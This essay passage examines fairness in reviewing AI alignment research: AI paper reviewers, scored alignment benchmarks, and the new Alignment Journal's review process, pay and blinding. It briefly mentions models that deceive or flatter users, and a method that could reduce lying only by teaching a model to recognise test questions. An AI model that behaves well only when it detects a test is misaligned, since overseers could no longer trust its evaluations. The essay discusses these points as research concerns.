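Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses about the AI and human reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. But they thought AI reviews emphasized minor issues more and contained more technical errors of their own. People chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from AI, so these ratings may partly reflect their attitudes towards AI.

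Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would struggle to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have noticed. Only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

The team also measured error detection directly. One AI model inserted mistakes into papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered versions, and another judged whether the reviews identified the mistakes.

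| Type of mistake | One simple request for a review | Full AAAI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

A review with a 64 percent chance of finding a serious flaw would be very useful for a post that nobody else has read. If such a review found no serious flaw in the post from the earlier example, the post would have about a 74 percent chance of being sound, the same as if three careful readers had found nothing wrong. At a dollar per paper, reviewing every paper arXiv received in September 2026 would cost about $40,000.

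Real reviews would be less informative than this calculation suggests. Artificial mistakes may be easier to find than the ones experts make, and the test didn't measure the system's false alarm rate. The AAAI system listed weaknesses for every paper, so somebody still has to decide which ones are serious. Several reviews by the same model may also repeat the same mistake. The most practical use for a forum would be to show authors the criticisms before they post, then ask a human reader to check any serious ones that remain.

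### When a result can be scored

Research needs much less judgement when everyone accepts a test, because people can then compare methods by their scores without knowing who proposed them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) applied this approach to ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). AI agents at Anthropic, which have no degrees or famous supervisors, developed methods that reduced the failures, and the best of these beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

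An unknown researcher could compete in the same way. A laboratory or funder could publish a training set and a way to run new methods, keep the test questions secret, and rank the entries before revealing who submitted them. Keeping the questions secret would make it harder to win by memorising answers. The organisers would also need to limit each entrant's computing power, or a rich laboratory might win by running more experiments.

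Somebody still has to choose the test, and a good score may be misleading. A method could reduce lying on the test questions by teaching the model to recognise them, without changing its behaviour elsewhere. An outside team would have to try different questions to find out.

Many alignment papers can't be judged by an agreed score. A reviewer of a theory about future AI systems has to judge whether its assumptions are reasonable and whether the question matters. AI reviewers are weakest at this kind of judgement. In the *TASTE* experiment, even the best model was only somewhat better than chance at picking the research proposal an expert preferred. An AI reviewer could still check such a paper's proofs and references, leaving human readers more time to consider its assumptions.

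## Can a dedicated alignment journal judge work more fairly?

Conceptual and mathematical papers need expert readers, and unknown authors have trouble getting them. The Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors in October 2026, pays experts to read such papers and publishes an assessment of each one it accepts. Several of its rules should help unknown authors, but reviewers can still find out who wrote a paper. The journal is also too new for anyone to know whether it favours established researchers.

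### Earlier attempts

A 2021 LessWrong post argued for an alignment journal. Authors could send their work to machine learning venues, where reviewers often didn't know the field, or post it on a forum, where few people examined it in detail. Critics preferred to work through existing institutions. A new journal has no prestige, so publishing in it does little for an author's career, and people who need credentials send their best papers elsewhere.

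A few researchers then tried reviewing Alignment Forum posts in the detail expected of a journal review. They signed their reviews, and everybody could see who had written the posts. The trial could show whether alignment researchers gave one another useful feedback, but not whether they were kinder to well-known writers.

ILIAD ran a fuller trial after its 2024 conference, which had about 120 attendees. It took more than eight months to publish nine papers, and the organisers thought two months should be the limit. They had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They also found it hard to apply a consistent standard. However, they got enough submissions, and the overall quality was good.

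Assigning reviewers at random stops an editor from choosing one who is friendly to a famous author. But a reviewer who can't follow a paper has little to judge it by except the author's name, so finding a competent reviewer may be the better protection.

For the 2025 proceedings, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a public assessment of an accepted paper. This came to about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers couldn't tell whether the first reports were prompt because of the money or the conference deadline.

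### Who decides, and by what standard

Eight senior editors make the Alignment Journal's scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Vanessa Kosoy of the research organisations ALTER and CORAL, and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind. Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations, and seven senior researchers advise the journal. AISTOF is paying for the first year, with additional funding from SFF. Both also fund AI safety work directly, so the journal shares some funders with the researchers whose work its editors assess, although the editors decide what to publish.

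To be accepted, a paper must meet three main criteria. Its claims must be correct, it must improve our principled understanding of intelligent systems, and it must be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Its main claim should also matter apart from the particular model, dataset or benchmark the paper uses.

Editors reject papers that fail these criteria without sending them to reviewers. Common examples are benchmark papers, evaluations with no conceptual advance, and interpretability papers that report findings about a model without making a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

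Published criteria help newcomers, who don't have a friend on the board to tell them what the editors like. The Alignment Forum's membership standards were much harder to find out. But the journal's third criterion leaves a lot to the editors' judgement, and an editor who expects a prominent author's paper to be valuable may judge it valuable for that reason.

Riedel expects that editors can reject weak submissions by hand at first. The Alignment Journal is also working on an AI tool that points out errors an editor can check quickly. If the tool proves accurate, it might eventually return flawed papers to their authors before an editor sees them. Since AI reviewers have favoured famous universities in tests, the journal should remove authors' names and affiliations before running the tool.

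Authors who disagree with a decision can appeal to the full board of senior editors. They may also be able to take complaints about an editor to an ombudsman outside the editorial chain, a role that advisory board members can agree to fill. But the senior editors keep authority over all scholarly decisions, and a newcomer may hesitate to accuse people who could influence their next job or grant.

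### The first submissions

In September 2026 the journal accepted papers only by invitation, although authors could email to ask for one. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October, and MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that it had. That day, its homepage listed four papers under review and no published ones. The journal had found three of the nine reviewers it wanted for those four, and two of the papers had no reviewers.

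The journal probably invited at least some of these four papers. Editors can only invite authors whose work they have noticed, so the invitations probably favoured people who were already visible. The journal should report invited papers separately from the rest, because they are weak evidence of how it treats authors its editors don't know.

### How a paper gets through

The process combines the rules announced in September with the Alignment Journal's more tentative plans from April:

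1. The author posts the paper under their own name on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers, then submits it.
2. An editor rejects it immediately or sends it on for review.
3. The journal lists the paper publicly, and anyone can nominate themselves or somebody else to review it. Editors also search for reviewers and usually invite at most one person the author suggested.
4. The reviewers discuss the paper privately with the authors, who don't know who the reviewers are.
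5. If the paper is good enough, one reviewer writes a reviewer abstract, a short public assessment for potential readers. (The journal now calls this a review summary.) Authors don't have to endorse it, but they can withdraw the paper if nobody can agree on the wording.
6. The journal publishes the paper with the reviewer abstract and, by default, the reviewers' names.

The first step brings in another gatekeeper, because arXiv requires newcomers to get an endorsement, and somebody without contacts could have trouble getting one. The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that a server doesn't accept, but its rules include none for authors who can't find an endorser. It could easily add one.

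### What a reviewer would earn

The April plans included a trial formula for payments:

payment = *q* × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + abstract bonus,

where *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one. Appendices don't count as pages, the deadline is four weeks, and the bonus for writing the reviewer abstract is $300. For a 30-page paper with two reviewers, the payments might look like this:

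| | Ordinary review after three weeks | Excellent review after two weeks, plus reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $700 | $700 |
| Quality bonus | $0 | $700 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Abstract bonus | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $800 | $1,900 |

The journal would spend $2,700 on this paper, slightly less than the average of about $3,000 that it considers reasonable.

Paying reviewers could help unknown authors most when the journal sends out review invitations. In the Nobel experiment, researchers were more willing to review a paper when the invitation named the laureate. A fee gives them a reason to agree to review an obscure author's paper too, though nobody has tested whether it narrows the gap in willingness.

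The quality bonus is riskier. The journal has considered letting editors, authors and other reviewers help judge which reviews are excellent. If authors have a say, a reviewer could lose $700 by annoying them. The journal also acknowledges that editors might pay their friends more. An editor from another institution could check a sample of the bonuses without knowing who wrote the reviews.

Some people can't accept the money, including many government researchers and foreign students on certain visas. The journal plans to let reviewers direct their fee to a charity, but admits this is a much weaker incentive.

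### Is hiding the author hopeless?

The April plans describe author confidentiality as "hopeless" because reviewers can find preprints and AI models can infer who wrote a text. The September rules go further and require every paper to have a public version with the authors' names.

The experiments on visible names suggest that the editors gave up on blinding too easily. In the ecology trial, hiding names changed the scores even though many reviewers could guess the authors. Reviewers will probably identify authors more often in alignment, because someone who volunteers to review a paper may already have read the preprint. Even so, blinding protects authors whom reviewers don't recognise, who are mostly the ones who need it.

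The preprint rule is useful because readers can use a paper while the journal is considering it, and can still find it if the journal rejects it. The journal could keep the rule and still send reviewers a copy without the authors' names, asking them not to look for the preprint until they have submitted their first report. Authors would have to prepare a second PDF, which takes a few minutes.

The journal already does something similar, perhaps by accident. On 22 October its public list showed each paper's title, keywords and abstract, but no authors. This might keep volunteers from all choosing papers by famous authors, much as the IETF's nameless announcements reduced the advantage of prominent members. Anyone can still find out who wrote a paper by searching for its title, but many people won't bother.

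### Who reviews, and what readers learn

Self-nomination lets a qualified person review a paper even if no editor has heard of them. It also lets an author's friends volunteer. At *PLOS ONE*, an author's past collaborators were more lenient than other reviewers. The alignment journal's editors assess volunteers' expertise and think the risk of bias is probably lower than with reviewers suggested by authors. They should also check for recent co-authorship, which is easy to automate.

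The journal's AI search for reviewers could be more useful, because it is partly meant to find experts who aren't closely connected to the field through citations or colleagues. A statistician who has never heard of a leading alignment researcher can't be impressed by the name. However, outsiders may reject assumptions that the field has good reasons to accept, so pairing an insider with an outsider seems sensible. The AI may also mostly suggest people with a large public record, which would give prominent researchers even more influence as reviewers.

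Reviewer abstracts help later, when readers decide what to trust. For the 2025 proceedings, ILIAD told reviewers to explain a paper's deficiencies instead of just calling it weak, so that readers wouldn't have to rely on anyone's reputation. One of these abstracts assessed a neural network paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, a prominent computer scientist who now advises the journal. The reviewer called one result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", but still useful.

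That reviewer stayed anonymous, while the reviewers in the journal's other two reprinted examples signed their names. Three examples can't show that anonymity makes people more candid, but greater candor is a plausible reason to keep the option.

A reviewer abstract mainly helps an unknown author by attaching an expert's specific reasons to read the paper once it is accepted. When the author is famous, it mainly helps readers by listing the caveats. It can't help an author whose paper the journal rejects, and it doesn't remove bias from the review, since its writer may have known the author's name from the start.

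Publishing reviewers' names holds them accountable for approving a flawed paper by a famous author, but not for unfairly rejecting a sound paper by an unknown one, because reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous. The journal admits that a reviewer could block a good paper this way. Publishing names also puts junior reviewers at risk if they criticise an influential author's paper and it is accepted anyway. Their names then appear with the paper, and with only two reviewers, the author can probably guess who wrote the hostile report. Letting reviewers stay anonymous on request would reduce this risk.

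The journal also plans to give awards to outstanding papers so that it can keep a modest bar for acceptance. Its organisers recognise that editors would then confer most of the prestige through a process that is less transparent and harder to appeal. Fair acceptance decisions would matter less if famous authors won most of the awards. The board could choose a shortlist from anonymised papers and their reviewer abstracts, and look at names only to exclude editors with conflicts of interest.

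### Ratings without acceptance or rejection

The Unjournal, founded by the economist David Reinstein, pays experts to evaluate research that is already public. It publishes their evaluations and numerical ratings but doesn't accept or reject papers. It links to papers instead of publishing them, so authors can still submit their work to a journal. The Alignment Journal doesn't allow later publication in another journal or conference.

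*Global priorities*, a strategy document from The Unjournal, argues that people usually judge a paper by the prestige of its journal, and that getting published seems to depend partly on personal connections. A detailed public evaluation should be more informative than a journal's name.

Ratings also limit the damage from a slight preference for a known author. Suppose two equally good papers deserve 69 points out of 100, but the famous author's paper gets 72. A journal that requires 70 points accepts only that paper. If published ratings replace the accept-or-reject decision, the bias remains, but readers see a three-point difference and the evaluators' reasons, and can reasonably treat the papers as equals.

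The Unjournal is still a gatekeeper, because it has to choose what to evaluate. Its *Research candidates for evaluation* lets people suggest papers and rate how much each one deserves an evaluation. An optional view hides other people's scores until the user has given their own. This is a good defence against herding, but the view still shows each paper's source information, so it isn't designed to prevent prestige bias.

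The Unjournal focuses on economics, social science and policy-relevant research, including AI governance, so most technical alignment papers currently fall outside its scope. In April 2026, its *Team Discussion* (2026) asked whether it should cover more technical AI safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal. The two already cooperate to some extent, as Reinstein co-wrote the announcement that the journal was open for submissions.

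There is a good case for some overlap between the Alignment Journal and The Unjournal, because the journal publishes assessments only of papers it accepts, whereas The Unjournal could evaluate an influential report that a laboratory never submits anywhere. The journal welcomes counterexamples and refutations of published results, so critics of famous work can publish there, but they have to write a whole paper first. The Unjournal can pay an expert to examine the original work.

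### What the journal could measure

The journal has promised to publish aggregate data about its process as long as this doesn't breach confidentiality. Outsiders can already collect some of that data. The journal lists every paper it sends for review, so anyone who saves the list can see which ones it never publishes and look up the authors from their preprints. Outsiders can't see which papers the editors rejected without review. Those decisions are the most important to report, because the editor makes them quickly, can see the author's name, and has no reviewer to disagree.

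For known and unknown authors separately, the journal could report:

- how many papers it received and how many it rejected without review;
- how many people volunteered to review each paper, and how long it took to fill the places;
- the reviewers' first recommendations and the final decisions;
- how many authors appealed and how many succeeded.

The journal should define "known" before looking at the results, for example by whether any author has written a paper with an editor or advisor. In the first year, the groups may be so small that readers could identify individuals from the figures, so the journal might have to combine several years.

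Acceptance rates alone won't settle whether the journal is biased, because established researchers may submit better papers. For better evidence, the journal could run a small experiment. Once two reviewers had agreed to assess a paper, it would randomly choose one to receive a copy without the authors' names. Both would score the paper privately before any discussion and say whether they knew who wrote it. If names help famous authors, the gap between the named and anonymous scores should be larger for their papers than for everyone else's.

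This experiment would add almost no work, since the journal already wants at least two reviewers per paper. If scores are as noisy as they were at NeurIPS in 2014 and half the papers come from known authors, the journal would need about 95 papers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point advantage on a ten-point scale. Detecting a half-point advantage would take about 380. ILIAD's proceedings handled around 25 submissions, so the journal may need several years to detect any bias that isn't large. It could get an answer sooner by running the experiment jointly with ILIAD and other small venues.
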